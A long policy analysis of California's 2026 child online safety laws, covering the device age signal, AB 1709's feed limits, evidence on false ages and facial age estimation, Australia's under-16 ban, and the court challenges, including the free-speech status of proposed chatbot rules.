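Critics of age checks often point to Discord, a messaging service popular with gamers. In October 2025 Discord said that hackers had broken into a customer service supplier and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The supplier had the photos because it handled users' appeals against decisions about their age.

The September 2026 breach of 153 million driving licence scans was far larger. *Age assurance stories* (Masnick, 2026) describes how the security journalist Brian Krebs traced it to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company whose customers include Hertz, FedEx and Target. Krebs asked people in the database to compare the date of each scan with their calendars, and some had shown their licence to a car hire company or a cannabis shop that day. One of the licences for sale, at $100, belonged to the Secretary of Defense.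 The FBI opened an inquiry.

IDScan.net also checks ages for websites, but many of the stolen scans seem to have come from shop counters, so the breach is poor evidence of how often *online* age checks leak. It does show that a specialist company with security certificates can lose a huge collection of documents and not notice for more than a year. EFF is referring to this risk when it calls such databases "honeypots".

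Both breaches support California's choice of a declared age over the document checks in other states. If hackers broke into a video app that relied only on the signal, they would find age brackets but no licences or faces. The theft could still harm children, because the records would show which accounts belonged to children.

In the fallback check, though, many adults who appeal after a platform mistakes them for minors will send a photo of an identity document. Discord's supplier held photos of users' documents because of such appeals. The final rules should require platforms to delete these photos as soon as they decide the appeal.

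### Whether liability will lead companies to demand documents

EFF expects liability to push companies to demand proof of age, even though the device law does not require it. EFF predicts the same for AB 1709 in its veto letter.

A social media company that receives a signal that a user is an adult has little to gain from asking for a passport as well, because the law already treats the signal as the primary indicator of age and the request would drive some customers away. Google's documentation also suggests that apps won't be able to single out adults who have never proved their age. Where a law requires sharing the signal but not verifying age, as in California, an adult's signal is the same whether or not Google has checked a document.

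Companies have more reason to ask for documents when there is no signal and they must use the fallback check. Most would probably begin with account history or a face scan, then ask people who fail for documents. Many older teenagers have none. EFF warns that face scans and similar systems have historically made more errors for some races and for one gender, so people in those groups may be asked for documents more often.

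Private lawsuits are a more plausible reason for companies to scan faces than the statutory penalties are. Suppose a 13-year-old's phone reports that its user is an adult, the child comes to harm on a social network, and the family sues for negligent design. Their lawyer would ask why a company with sophisticated age estimation software had trusted a typed birth date. The device law's good-faith shield might not protect the company from such a claim. Apple also tells developers that they are "solely responsible" for complying with the law, so developers cannot expect Apple to share the blame. A cautious company might scan faces to protect itself in court, even though no statute requires it.

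Supporters argue, with good reason, that removing the signal would lead to more scans. SB 976 would still apply, so every adult who wanted a personalised feed would have to go through the fallback check. EFF's position is consistent, since it opposes age gates in general, but a legislator who planned to keep SB 976 would protect privacy by keeping the signal too.

### How the system could grow

EFF's second argument is that age systems expand. California's system gained three new uses before any phone had sent a signal under the act, and the Attorney General can also extend AB 1709 to more features and platforms.

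Legislators also narrowed the system in 2026 by dropping the browser scheme and excluding open-source operating systems. Supporters would add that a shared signal is meant to be put to new uses, because each new child safety law would otherwise need its own age check.

More laws that rely on declared ages would do limited damage to privacy compared with requiring proof of age, and most of the technical work for requiring proof is already done. Apple's interface can already report that it checked an age against a payment card or government ID, and Google's has separate codes for a selfie and a digital ID. Both companies use these features only where a law calls for them. California could adopt document checks by amending a few sentences of law, and app developers would need to make few changes to their software. This is EFF's best evidence that the present system could become stricter, although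 legislators would still have to vote for the change in public.

### What a child under 16 would lose

The software that social media companies use to hold children's attention also introduces them to people they would never have found otherwise. EFF focuses on these connections in its veto letter. It argues that AB 1709 covers nearly every system that recommends users' posts, and that young people rely on those systems to share art, practise their religion and take part in politics. Under the bill, young people would lose some of their audience and some of what they read.

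A gay 14-year-old in a small town may know no one else who is gay. A personalised feed might show him other gay teenagers' videos within a day. Under AB 1709 he can still search for these teenagers, follow them and exchange messages, but he has to know what to look for. If he posts a video, the platform cannot recommend it to other under-16s based on their interests, though it can recommend it to adults.

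Platforms could replace part of what he loses. AB 1709 allows recommendations based on information that the platform does not keep linked to the user and that does not concern his past viewing. A menu from which he picked topics on each visit would probably qualify, provided the app deleted his choices afterwards. A company would have to decide that building one for its under-16 users was worth the effort.

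Supporters deny that the law cuts children off. Common Sense Media argued in its *Statement on California Assembly Passage of AB 1709* that the bill "goes after the design, not the speech" and that children could still find information online. The bill banned accounts when the group wrote this, and the description fits the final law much better, because children can now post and talk to each other. Children who already know what they want will lose little, but the boy in the small town will lose more, at least until he finds the right accounts to follow.

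Woodhull Freedom Foundation's *Coalition Opposition re. A.B. 1709* (2026) called excluding young people from social media an extreme measure that did not match the risks. The change from an account ban to a feature ban answers much of that complaint, but not for EFF, which would prefer strong privacy laws for people of all ages, aimed at companies that make money from surveillance. Such laws need no age check, but on their own they would not stop an app from autoplaying videos late into the night.

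### EPIC's support for limits on design

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research group that has worked on privacy for 30 years, often sides with EFF. It opposed AB 1709's account ban but supported limits on addictive features. When the amended bill passed, EPIC (2026) commended the Legislature, and one of its directors, Megan Iorio, said that "design features that manipulate kids are the problem".

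In a June letter to a Senate committee, EPIC explained why it thought a ban would fail. A company could comply by deleting children's accounts and leaving its product unchanged, as companies were already doing in Florida. Children who got around the ban would then use the adult version with no protection. EPIC also feared that a court defeat for the ban could endanger California's other design laws.

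EPIC accepts age checks but wants fewer of them. It proposed that platforms switch off addictive features for everyone and check age only when a user asks to turn one on. A 60-year-old who was happy with posts from her friends would never face a check, and adults would get an addictive feed only if they chose one. EPIC also wanted to stop platforms from pestering people to turn the features on.

AB 1709 adopts part of EPIC's plan. It requires an age check only before a platform provides an addictive feature, but the platform does not have to wait until the user asks for that feature. Waiting would make little difference on a phone that sends an age signal. In a browser, it would spare many adults a face scan, and the Attorney General could encourage it in the rules for the fallback check.

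Critics of the original bill also disagreed about how much parents should decide. Reason Foundation's *California Assembly Bill 1709 would violate the First Amendment* (2026) objected that a ban would take decisions away from families. EPIC wanted to remove parental consent even from SB 976, arguing that requiring consent makes parents enforce the state's rules and leaves some children unprotected.

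### When a parent sets the age

SB 976's consent rule for 16- and 17-year-olds could hurt some of the teenagers EFF worries about. A 17-year-old lesbian whose parents disapprove of her would need their permission for a personalised feed, and asking might prompt questions about what she wants to see. The device signal is less intrusive than the consent systems in other states. It does not tell her parents which apps she has downloaded, while a parent in Utah will receive a request for each app.

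Her parents could still misuse the signal by entering a false age. If they said she was 12, every app would receive the under-13 bracket, and services that exclude children that young might close her account. The act sets no penalty for the parents, and companies may not prompt her to correct the error. She could try to convince each company of her real age, but that would be hard without an identity document.

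Supporters can fairly say that hostile parents already have stronger tools, such as blocking apps or taking the phone away. But those tools usually work only on devices the parents control. A developer that knows her age can also apply it when she uses her account on its website, so the false age could limit what she sees on a library computer too.

The act could cause problems for children in foster care, whose carers are often not their legal guardians. It defines an account holder as "an individual who is at least 18" or a minor's parent or guardian. Read literally, the first part covers any adult, including a foster carer or social worker. But if a court limited it to adults setting up their own devices, there might be nobody in the foster home with the authority to enter the child's age. A child who moves between homes may also keep a phone on which a previous carer entered the wrong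 age.

The act overlooks emancipated minors, whom a court has freed from their parents' control. Its definition of an account holder excludes their parents, but it also excludes an emancipated 17-year-old living alone, because she is under 18. In practice, the phone will probably accept the answer she gives at setup. Legislators could fix this omission, and that of foster carers, by adding both groups to the definition.

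AB 1709 gives its advisory commission some responsibility for these groups. According to GovBuddy's copy of the law, at least one member must have experience with LGBTQ+ civil rights or policy on LGBTQ+ youth. Expertise in advocacy for foster youth can qualify someone for one of the other seats, but no seat is reserved for it. The commission may advise the state on safe access to online communities for isolated LGBTQ+ teenagers. The law does not require the commission to study the subject and does not give it the power to obtain data from the platforms.

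## Does a declared age identify the children?

California's device signal protects a 14-year-old only if somebody has entered her correct age on her phone. The closest evidence on how often that will happen comes from Britain and Australia, and most of it concerns ages that children entered on social media rather than ages that parents entered on phones.

### Children's false ages on social media

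Ofcom, the British regulator, commissioned the research firm Yonder to estimate how many children had online profiles that made them look older than they were, according to Ofcom's *Children user ages chart pack*. The BBC's *A third of children have adult social media accounts* reports that 47% of 8- to 15-year-olds had a "user age" of 16 or over in 2022. Among 8- to 12-year-olds, 39% had a user age of 16 or over and 23% had one of 18 or over, according to Advanced Television's *Ofcom*.

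Many of these children probably never claimed to be 16. Social networks usually refuse anyone under 13, so a 10-year-old who wants an account says she is 13. Ofcom points out that the false age then rises with the real one. When she turns 13, the platform treats her as 16.

For that reason, 47% is probably too high a forecast for California's signal. The device law doesn't require phones to turn away a 10-year-old, so she has less reason to lie when setting one up. But if she does enter a false birth date, the error will persist in the same way as she gets older, and every app will receive an age signal based on it.

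A newer British figure is unlikely. Ofcom repeated the survey several times but cancelled the fifth wave because its new child-protection codes and other changes online had made the method "no longer feasible", according to Ofcom's *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*.

### Parents' answers and shared devices

Among British 8- to 12-year-olds with an underage profile, up to half had set up at least one themselves, and up to two-thirds had help from a parent or guardian. (A child with several profiles can belong to both groups.) This weakens the argument that parents will give a child's true age. Some may have helped without noticing the birth date, but others must have known that their child was too young for the service.

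Australian children reported much less help from their parents. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 in March and April 2026, three months after the country banned under-16s from having accounts on the main social networks. Of the 357 who still had an account, 10.9% said a parent had helped them get around the platform's age restriction (*Early days, early insights*, 2026). The share might have been higher if platforms had checked ages more strictly, since many children had no restriction to get around.

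Neither figure shows how many parents would enter a false age while setting up a phone. Researchers have hardly studied that question, although California's system depends on the answer.

The evidence on shared and inherited devices is just as limited. About 30% of the Australian children had recently used a restricted platform without their own account. Some may have used a parent's or sibling's account, perhaps on that person's device, while others may have watched videos without logging in. The survey doesn't separate these groups or count children who inherited a phone.

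Among parents whose children used social media, the share who didn't know about it also rose, from 23.3% before the ban to 33.3% three months later. A device signal works better than many parental controls in these cases, because a parent who enters a child's true age doesn't need to know which apps the child will install. The signal fails if the child has a second phone that the parent doesn't know about.

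AVPA, the trade group for companies that sell age checks, says a 15-year-old can buy a handset with cash, activate it with a prepaid SIM card from a supermarket and create an Apple or Google account with any birth date, according to Biometric Update's *App store age brackets power California age assurance law*. Nobody has counted how many teenagers would go to this trouble. Using an old phone from home would be cheaper, and if its owner is still signed in, the teenager would not need to enter a false birth date.

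### How well software judges age from a face

Estimating age from the face is the main alternative for people who don't want to show a document. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation software that companies submit. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the first six algorithms on about 11 million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. On one set of visa photographs, the best algorithm was wrong by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best one in 2014.

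Facial age estimation software is more accurate if it also has an older photograph of the same person at a known age. In a comparison that NIST presented in 2025, the extra photograph cut one algorithm's average error from 3.02 years to 1.99 and another's from 3.00 to 2.61. A social network that holds years of dated photographs could in principle use this method, but it would have to analyse its users' faces.

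To allow for errors near the legal age, companies often set a "challenge age" well above it. If the challenge age is 25, anyone who looks younger must prove their age in some other way. NIST measures the share of 14- to 17-year-olds the software wrongly judges to be over 25. On the immigration office photographs, the rates in May 2024 ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. By May 2026 the best algorithm had a rate of 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

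A high challenge age burdens young adults. If the software correctly judges a woman to be 20, she still has to prove in another way that she is over 18.

Telling a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old is much harder than telling a child from a 25-year-old. NIST tests ages 13 to 16 separately. In October 2024 the leading algorithm, from the British company Yoti, had an average error of 1.88 years for this group but placed only 57% of them in the 13-to-16 range, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. It also placed 8.3% of 8- to 12-year-olds in that range.

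Accuracy also depends on who is in the photograph. Hanaoka and colleagues found that sex, region of birth, age and image quality all strongly affected accuracy, and that no algorithm was best for everyone. In the mid-teens, West African girls and Eastern European boys were at opposite extremes for several algorithms, with one group's ages overestimated the most and the other's underestimated the most. More children will get through in groups whose ages the software tends to overestimate, and more adults will have to show a document in groups whose ages it underestimates. According to Biometric Update, the newest algorithms have narrowed these gaps but not closed them.

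NIST tests age-estimation software on stored photographs, so its results don't show whether a child can pass by wearing make-up, holding up someone else's picture or trying again in better light. Australia's ban provided some evidence on all three.

### Australia's trial and its account ban

Australia tested age assurance products before its ban began. Its Age Assurance Technology Trial covered more than 60 products from 48 suppliers and involved over 1,000 schoolchildren as well as adult mystery shoppers, according to *Explaining age assurance* (Rijo, 2026). The trial's final report, published in August 2025, concluded that no single technology suits every use. Services did better if they started with information they already had, such as the age of an account, then estimated the user's age, and asked for a document only if still unsure.

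The ban took effect on 10 December 2025 and requires platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. By mid-December, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, and by early March they had blocked more than 300,000 others, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026).

These figures are counts of accounts, not children. One child may have had accounts on five platforms, and some of the accounts were no longer in use. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the 4.7 million accounts belonged to 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. But Australia has only about 2.5 million children of those ages in total, and parents told eSafety that only about half of them had an account before the ban.

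In a survey of 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds, the share who said their child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. In a separate survey, children reported a smaller fall, from 52.4% to 42.1%. The results may differ because the surveys covered different ages and dates, but some parents may also have been wrong about their children's accounts.

Use of the platforms hardly changed. Before the ban, 85.9% of the children had used at least one of the restricted platforms in the previous four weeks, and three months after it began, 81.5% had. About 13% of the children no longer had an account, but most of those children still used the platforms without one.

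That continued use would not necessarily break California's law, because AB 1709 restricts features instead of accounts.

The children's reasons for still having accounts are the most useful part of the survey for California. They could give more than one.

| Reason for still having an account | Share of the 357 children | What a device signal would change |
|---|---|---|
| The platform had not asked for confirmation of age | 50.2% | The app would have to request an age range |
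| The account listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | A true age on the phone would normally override the false one |
| The platform's check got the age wrong | 18.2% | A true age on the phone would normally take the place of that check |
| Another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% | Make-up would no longer help, but someone else's phone would |
| A parent helped | 10.9% | Probably little, since the parent could enter a false age on the phone |

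The first row is the best evidence for California's approach. Half of these children kept their accounts without having to deceive anyone. One parent told eSafety that her daughter's accounts stayed active even though the girl had signed up with her real birth date. California's law would not let a platform ignore an age it had received.

Some platforms in Australia also undermined their own checks by encouraging children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age test, or by letting them repeat the same test until it judged them to be 16 or over. In California, a face scan that happened to judge a child to be 16 or over would probably not be convincing enough to override a signal that the child is 13 to 15.

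The survey cannot show how accurate the platforms' checks were. The 18.2% is a share of the children who still had accounts, so it leaves out everyone the checks correctly identified. The figure also dates from early in the policy, and eSafety warns that it is too soon to judge the long-term effect.

The regulator mostly blames the platforms. In March it opened investigations into Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. To prove a breach, it has to show that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, not just that some children still have accounts, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. By October the government was preparing to sue, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Social media ban*. In November the country's highest court heard challenges to the ban itself, according to McGuirk (2026) in *Australia’s highest court hears challenges to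 social media ban for children*.

### A calculation for 1,000 users

Suppose 1,000 people open a video app with addictive features, and 200 of them are under 16. An age check can classify a child under 16 as 16 or older, or it can wrongly restrict a user who is old enough.

The calculation combines measured rates with these assumptions:

- The 200 children include equal numbers at each age from 10 to 15, and the other 800 users include equal numbers at each age from 16 to 75.
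- Everyone aged 16 or over gives their true age and uses their own device.
- Children who set up their own phones give a false age as often as British children had one on social media, which is 47% of the time.
- Face estimation errs upwards as often as downwards, and its errors follow a bell curve. The average error is 1.88 years when the pass mark is 16 and three years when it is 25.

| Check | Children missed, out of 200 | Users wrongly restricted, out of 800 | Measured part |
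|---|---|---|---|
| Age typed into the app by the child | 94 | 0 | The 47% rate |
| Device signal, favourable case | 39 | 0 | The 47% rate, but for social media profiles |
| Device signal, unfavourable case | 78 | 0 | The 47% rate, but for social media profiles |
| Face estimation with a pass mark of 16 | 31 | 12 | The average error for ages 13 to 16 |
| Face estimation with a pass mark of 25 | 3 | 120 | The 1.7% rate for ages 14 to 17 |

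In the favourable case, parents enter the true age for 140 children, 40 children set up their own phones, and 20 use a device that reports an adult user. The signal misses 47% of the children who set up their own phones, or about 19, and all 20 of those whose device reports an adult. In the unfavourable case, the three groups are 80, 80 and 40. Both splits are invented because nobody has measured the real one.

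The row for a pass mark of 16 needs a model because NIST's 57% figure doesn't measure how often the software places children on the correct side of 16. NIST counts it as an error when the software judges a 14-year-old to be 12, but a platform would still be right to restrict her. It counts a 15-year-old judged to be 16 as a success, although he would get the addictive feed.

NIST's first round of tests offers a rough check on the model. No algorithm placed more than 0.9% of people aged 17 and over in the 13-to-16 range. At that rate, about 7 of the 800 older users would be placed in that range, fewer than the model's 12. If the software tends to overestimate ages near this range, it will restrict fewer older users than the table shows but miss more than 31 children.

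The two methods also miss different children. In the model, face estimation with a pass mark of 16 would pass a child of 15 and a half about 42% of the time, but a child of 12 and a half only about 7% of the time. Declared ages fail across the whole age range, and 39% of British 8- to 12-year-olds have a user age of 16 or over. Missing a 10-year-old is arguably worse than missing a boy a month before his sixteenth birthday. For young children, though, declared ages might be more accurate on devices than on social media, because a parent is more likely to set up a 10-year-old's phone than a 15-year-old's.

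Repeated attempts would weaken face estimation. A child with a 15% chance of passing each time would have a 56% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, if the results were independent. They wouldn't be fully independent, since each attempt uses the same face, but a platform that allows unlimited attempts should expect to miss far more than 31 children.

A pass mark of 25 misses almost no children, and the 120 people it holds back can still prove their age in another way. About 94 of them are adults. Asking that many adults for a document seems excessive for a law about autoplay, but many legislators would accept it for pornography or gambling.

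The comparison depends mainly on who sets up the children's phones. If most parents do it and answer truthfully, the device signal identifies children almost as well as a single face scan with a pass mark of 16, restricts fewer older users and needs no pictures. If many children set up their own phones or use an adult's, the signal misses more than twice as many children as the scan does.

### Whether a declared age counts as age assurance

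AVPA calls California's law "a parental control framework, not an age assurance framework". It argues that the signal doesn't show a service whether the person using it is the age claimed, or how anyone established that age.

Official definitions only partly support AVPA. According to Rijo, the international standard ISO/IEC 27566-1 recognises verification, estimation, inference from existing information, and repeated checks during a session. A declared age fits none of these, but it seems to fit "asserted", the lowest of four confidence levels in another standard, IEEE 2089.1.

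Ofcom doesn't accept a declared age as "highly effective" age assurance, and eSafety told platforms before the ban that a self-declared age alone was not sufficient. The more serious objection to California's law is therefore that it makes the weakest kind of evidence the primary legal indicator of a user's age.

Supporters reply that the signal is only a starting point, because a developer's own "clear and convincing" information overrides it. The override helps when a boy's account has mentioned his school year for months, but it does little for a 15-year-old with a new phone and a new account, because the company has almost no information about him.

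Face estimation might not fill that gap, for the same reason a chatbot company's age prediction might not. In the favourable case above, 839 users have phones that report an age of 16 or over. If the platform scanned all their faces with a pass mark of 16, it would flag about 33 of the 39 children among them, along with about 12 older users. About 73% of the flagged users would be children, which may fall short of "clear and convincing".

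AVPA is right that the signal cannot establish a user's age on its own. But the Australian results show that a weak signal can still be useful if companies have to act on it, because many platforms there had not asked users their age.

### What to measure in 2027

The most useful study would be a survey of Californian families after the July deadline for older devices. Researchers would ask each child under 16 which devices they use, who set each one up and whether it used to belong to someone else. With the family's permission, they would also open the settings and compare the age on the device with the child's real age. They would need to check the settings because a parent who had entered a false age might not admit it.

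By this calculation, if fewer than about 15% of under-16s have a main device that reports 16 or over, the signal catches at least as many children as a single face scan with a pass mark of 16. If the figure is closer to 40%, the case for a second check on social media is much stronger. A random sample of 800 children, about the size of eSafety's, would measure a 15% rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The researchers should also count devices that send no signal, because the children who use them depend on the fallback check for protection.

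Apple, Google and Microsoft could provide evidence that is easier to obtain by publishing how many Californian devices are in each age bracket. If the number in the 13-to-15 bracket was far below the number of Californians that age who own a phone, many of their phones would be reporting a different age or none at all. Platforms could also publish how often their own information overrode the signal, and whether it showed the user to be older or younger. If many adult signals turned out to belong to children, that would confirm AVPA's warning, but a small number might only mean that the platforms had not looked.

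No Californian law clearly requires anyone to collect these figures. Australia's regulator is in a stronger position. AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Australian government announced powers for the regulator to demand documents from platforms, and from app stores and age assurance companies that could help test the platforms' claims.

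Australia will also have more results to compare with California's. eSafety planned to survey families again in mid-2026 and at the end of that year, with a final round in November and December 2027. If Australian platforms are checking ages properly by then, the later rounds will show how many children still get through when a country relies on platforms' own checks.

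## Will the courts let these laws stand?

On 4 November 2026, Google, Meta and TikTok each asked a federal court to block AB 1709, the ban on addictive features for under-16s. They argue that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The age question at device setup is the easiest of California's new duties to defend, because it doesn't stop anyone from reading or writing anything. Some of the limits on chatbots' replies to children are the hardest to defend.

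### How courts test a law that limits speech

A court first asks whether a law restricts speech. If it doesn't, the state usually needs only a rational reason for it. If it does, the court asks whether the restriction depends on the content of the speech. A ban on election posters is content-based, because an official has to read a poster to know whether the ban applies. A ban on loud music after midnight is content-neutral, because only the volume and the hour matter.

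Content-based laws usually face strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, under which the state needs a substantial interest and may not burden much more speech than necessary, but need not choose the least restrictive method. Protecting children is an important interest under either test, so the outcome often depends on how closely the court examines the alternatives.

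California lost a similar case in 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down its ban on selling violent video games to minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the court applied strict scrutiny and held that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed".

Courts disagree about which legal test applies to social media laws. Florida bars children under 14 from having accounts on many social media platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A federal appeals court treated that law as content-neutral and lifted an order blocking it in November 2025, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Another appeals court held in 2026 that Ohio's parental consent law was content-based but upheld it under strict scrutiny.

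The outcome also depends on the type of challenge. In a facial challenge, a company or trade group contests the whole law and must show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. In an as-applied challenge, a company argues only that the law is unconstitutional for its own service, which requires detailed evidence about that service.

### Proof of age for pornography and for apps

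In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires proof of age on websites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. Minors have no right to such material, and the six justices in the majority saw the burden on adults as incidental, so they applied intermediate scrutiny. The three dissenting justices wanted strict scrutiny because adults have a right to the material.

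The ruling only partly helps California, because most posts on a social network are speech that a 14-year-old has a right to see. The Senate committee's staff wrote that it was unclear whether courts would give age checks for such speech the same leeway. But California can argue that entering a birth date is much less of a burden than the proof of age the Supreme Court accepted.

Texas's app store law tests how far that leeway extends. In December 2025, a week before the law was due to take effect, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it under strict scrutiny. He compared it to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door and turn away minors who lack a parent's consent. The law is now in force. The Supreme Court refused to block enforcement in July 2026, but did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

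### What the Ninth Circuit decided about California's earlier laws

The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states, and its rulings bind every federal trial judge there. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, brought a facial challenge to SB 976, California's 2024 law on social media feeds, before the court. In its *Opening Brief* (2025), NetChoice argued that the law's age checks violated the First Amendment and that the court could already rule on them. The California Attorney General replied in the *Answering Brief* that the challenge to the age checks was not ready for review and that waiting would cause NetChoice no hardship.

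The court sided with the state in September 2025. It found the challenge "unripe" because it could not tell whether the checks would deter people from speaking until the Attorney General had written the rules for them. The Attorney General has since published draft rules, and the state's ripeness defence will be much weaker once they are final. The fallback check relies on those rules and will then be an obvious target for a challenge, because it may require adults to scan their faces before they get a personalised feed of lawful posts.

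The Ninth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) also left the limits on feeds in place. The court reasoned that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive if it carries out human editorial decisions and less likely if it only gives users what they appear to want. NetChoice had not shown that enough feeds carried out human editorial decisions. At the hearing, Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the opinion, said addictive algorithms "might be actually worse than a carcinogen", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law*.

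The state lost on a rule that would have let parents hide the number of likes on posts. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice’s Attack on California’s Addictive Feed Regulation* explains that the court considered the rule content-based and rejected it under strict scrutiny because the state could have encouraged websites to offer voluntary filters instead.

The original 2022 design code has been in court longer. A trial judge blocked it in 2023 and again in March 2025. The Ninth Circuit narrowed the second order in March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). The court found that NetChoice had not shown that the code's coverage or its age estimation rule was invalid on its face. But it found that the limits on using children's data and on manipulative design were probably too vague for companies to tell what the law forbade.

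Both sides claimed success. NetChoice wrote that the court had found most of the code unconstitutional, while MLex ran the headline *Most of California’s age-appropriate design law can go forward* (2026). The dispute matters less now that AB 2246 has replaced the code's text. The ruling on age estimation still helps the state, because AB 2246 keeps the choice between estimating age and protecting everyone. But according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026), Judge Milan Smith limited that ruling to "the record before us", so better evidence could change the result.

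### Asking for an age at device setup

The challengers' best argument against the Digital Age Assurance Act is its breadth. The Texas pornography law covers websites with material that minors have no right to see, but California's device law covers every app in a store, including news and prayer apps. The act also requires everyone who sets up a new phone to state an age. Developers must write software to request the age signal, and some courts treat computer code as speech, so a volunteer who gives away a chess app could object that the state is compelling her speech.

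The state's best reply is that the act doesn't restrict what anyone can read or write. Under California's act, the bookseller in Pitman's comparison would ask each customer's age and let her in whatever she answered. An adult doesn't have to prove her age or give up her anonymity. The act also applies to apps regardless of their content, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny if it found that the act burdened speech at all.

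Challengers could answer that California asks for users' ages so that other laws can restrict what children see, and that a court should judge the system as a whole. That argument is stronger against AB 1709 than against the device law, because blocking AB 1709 would remove the restriction without ending the age signal. The device law should be safe if courts uphold the stricter Texas app store law. It could survive even if they strike down the Texas law, because it doesn't verify adults' ages or block downloads.

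### Withholding an addictive feed from under-16s

The best guide to AB 1709 is a ruling on SB 976, because the two laws define an addictive feed in almost the same words. After NetChoice's facial challenge failed, Google, Meta and TikTok brought as-applied challenges with evidence about their own feeds. On 5 August 2026, federal judge Edward Davila refused to block SB 976's limits while those cases continued (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

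The companies compared themselves to newspaper editors. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a politician's reply to criticism, because choosing what to print is part of the editor's own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to social networks that remove or demote posts under their own standards. The companies argued that personalising a feed is part of the same editorial process, since their engineers decide what the software should look for.

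Davila distinguished removing posts from ranking them. When Meta removes hate speech, it applies a written rule that reflects a human judgment. Its software then ranks the remaining posts by predicting how likely a particular user is to like each one, comment on it or watch it to the end. A feed can fill up with cat videos even if nobody at the company has a view on them. Davila called such a feed a "mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

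The companies also argued that the limits violated their users' right to receive information. Davila answered that the posts remain on the platform and minors can search for them.

Davila's reasoning can be challenged on both points. Companies choose what their software predicts, and YouTube told the court that it aims for long-term satisfaction. Choosing that goal over maximizing clicks is arguably an editorial judgment. And search only helps a child who already knows what to look for. Davila noted that further evidence could show that the provisions are unconstitutional.

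The limits could survive even if the Ninth Circuit disagreed with him and treated feeds as speech. The Senate committee's staff expected AB 1709 to face intermediate scrutiny and thought it could pass that test, because children under 16 can still have accounts and see the same posts. The state would need evidence that withholding the feed reduces harm and that a narrower rule would be less effective. That is easier to argue because California dropped the account ban.

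The companies have appealed. Later in August, Davila declined to suspend the limits during the appeal because they had not shown that complying would irreparably harm them, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that the companies then asked the Ninth Circuit to block enforcement. They filed the request on 10 September, the day Newsom signed AB 1709.

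### The new suits against AB 1709

Google and Meta filed their November suits in the Northern District of California, where Davila sits, and TikTok filed in the Central District. All three want the courts to stop the state from enforcing the challenged provisions against their own services, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Google emphasises parents' choices, Meta its editorial freedom, and TikTok the need to redesign its service for younger users. The companies want rulings before the law takes effect on 1 January, as Lecher reported in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court* (2026).

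EPIC's *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge* describes the suits as mostly a repeat of the case the companies lost in August. EPIC supported the state in that case, and Davila cited EPIC's brief.

One argument is stronger against AB 1709 than it was against SB 976, because AB 1709 has no exception for parental consent. Google can argue that a law with that exception would protect most children while letting willing families decide for themselves. The state can reply that consent doesn't make the feed less compulsive, and that many parents would give it under pressure from their children. If a court accepts Davila's view that these feeds aren't speech, the missing exception will matter much less.

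TikTok sued in the Central District, where Davila's reasoning does not bind the judge. It could therefore win an early order there while Google and Meta lose in the Northern District, at least until the Ninth Circuit decides.

The November suits do not challenge the device law, the chatbot law or AB 2246. It is less clear whether anyone else has sued over them. Orrick's tracker, updated on 10 November, listed no such case, but it also omitted the suits against AB 1709.

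### Imposing child protections on chatbots

SB 1119 is more vulnerable to legal challenge because several of its rules, such as those on romance, claims of consciousness and flattery, concern the content of conversations. A prosecutor would have to read the chatbot's replies to judge whether the operator had done enough to prevent prohibited ones, which suggests that these rules are content-based. Challengers could cite *Brown*, in which the Supreme Court protected video games even though players help shape the story.

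The distinction that hurt social networks in Davila's court could help chatbot companies. Their staff write guidelines for how a chatbot should respond and train it to follow them, which is closer to a social network's written standards than to software that predicts which videos a user will like. Users can also argue that they have a right to receive a chatbot's replies, whether or not the chatbot itself has rights.

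The state's best counterargument is that SB 1119 regulates an unsafe product. No one at the company chose the words of a particular chatbot reply, and most of the rules require only reasonable measures. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide sued Character.AI, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that a chatbot's output was speech. California can add that minors have no right to obscene material and that preventing suicide is a compelling interest.

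A court could uphold some rules and block others, because these arguments don't apply equally to every part of the law. Among the content rules, those on self-harm and obscene material are the most likely to survive. The time limits and the default that turns off memory apply whatever the child discusses, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to them. The ban on excessive flattery is the hardest to defend because it depends on content and companies may find it too vague to follow.

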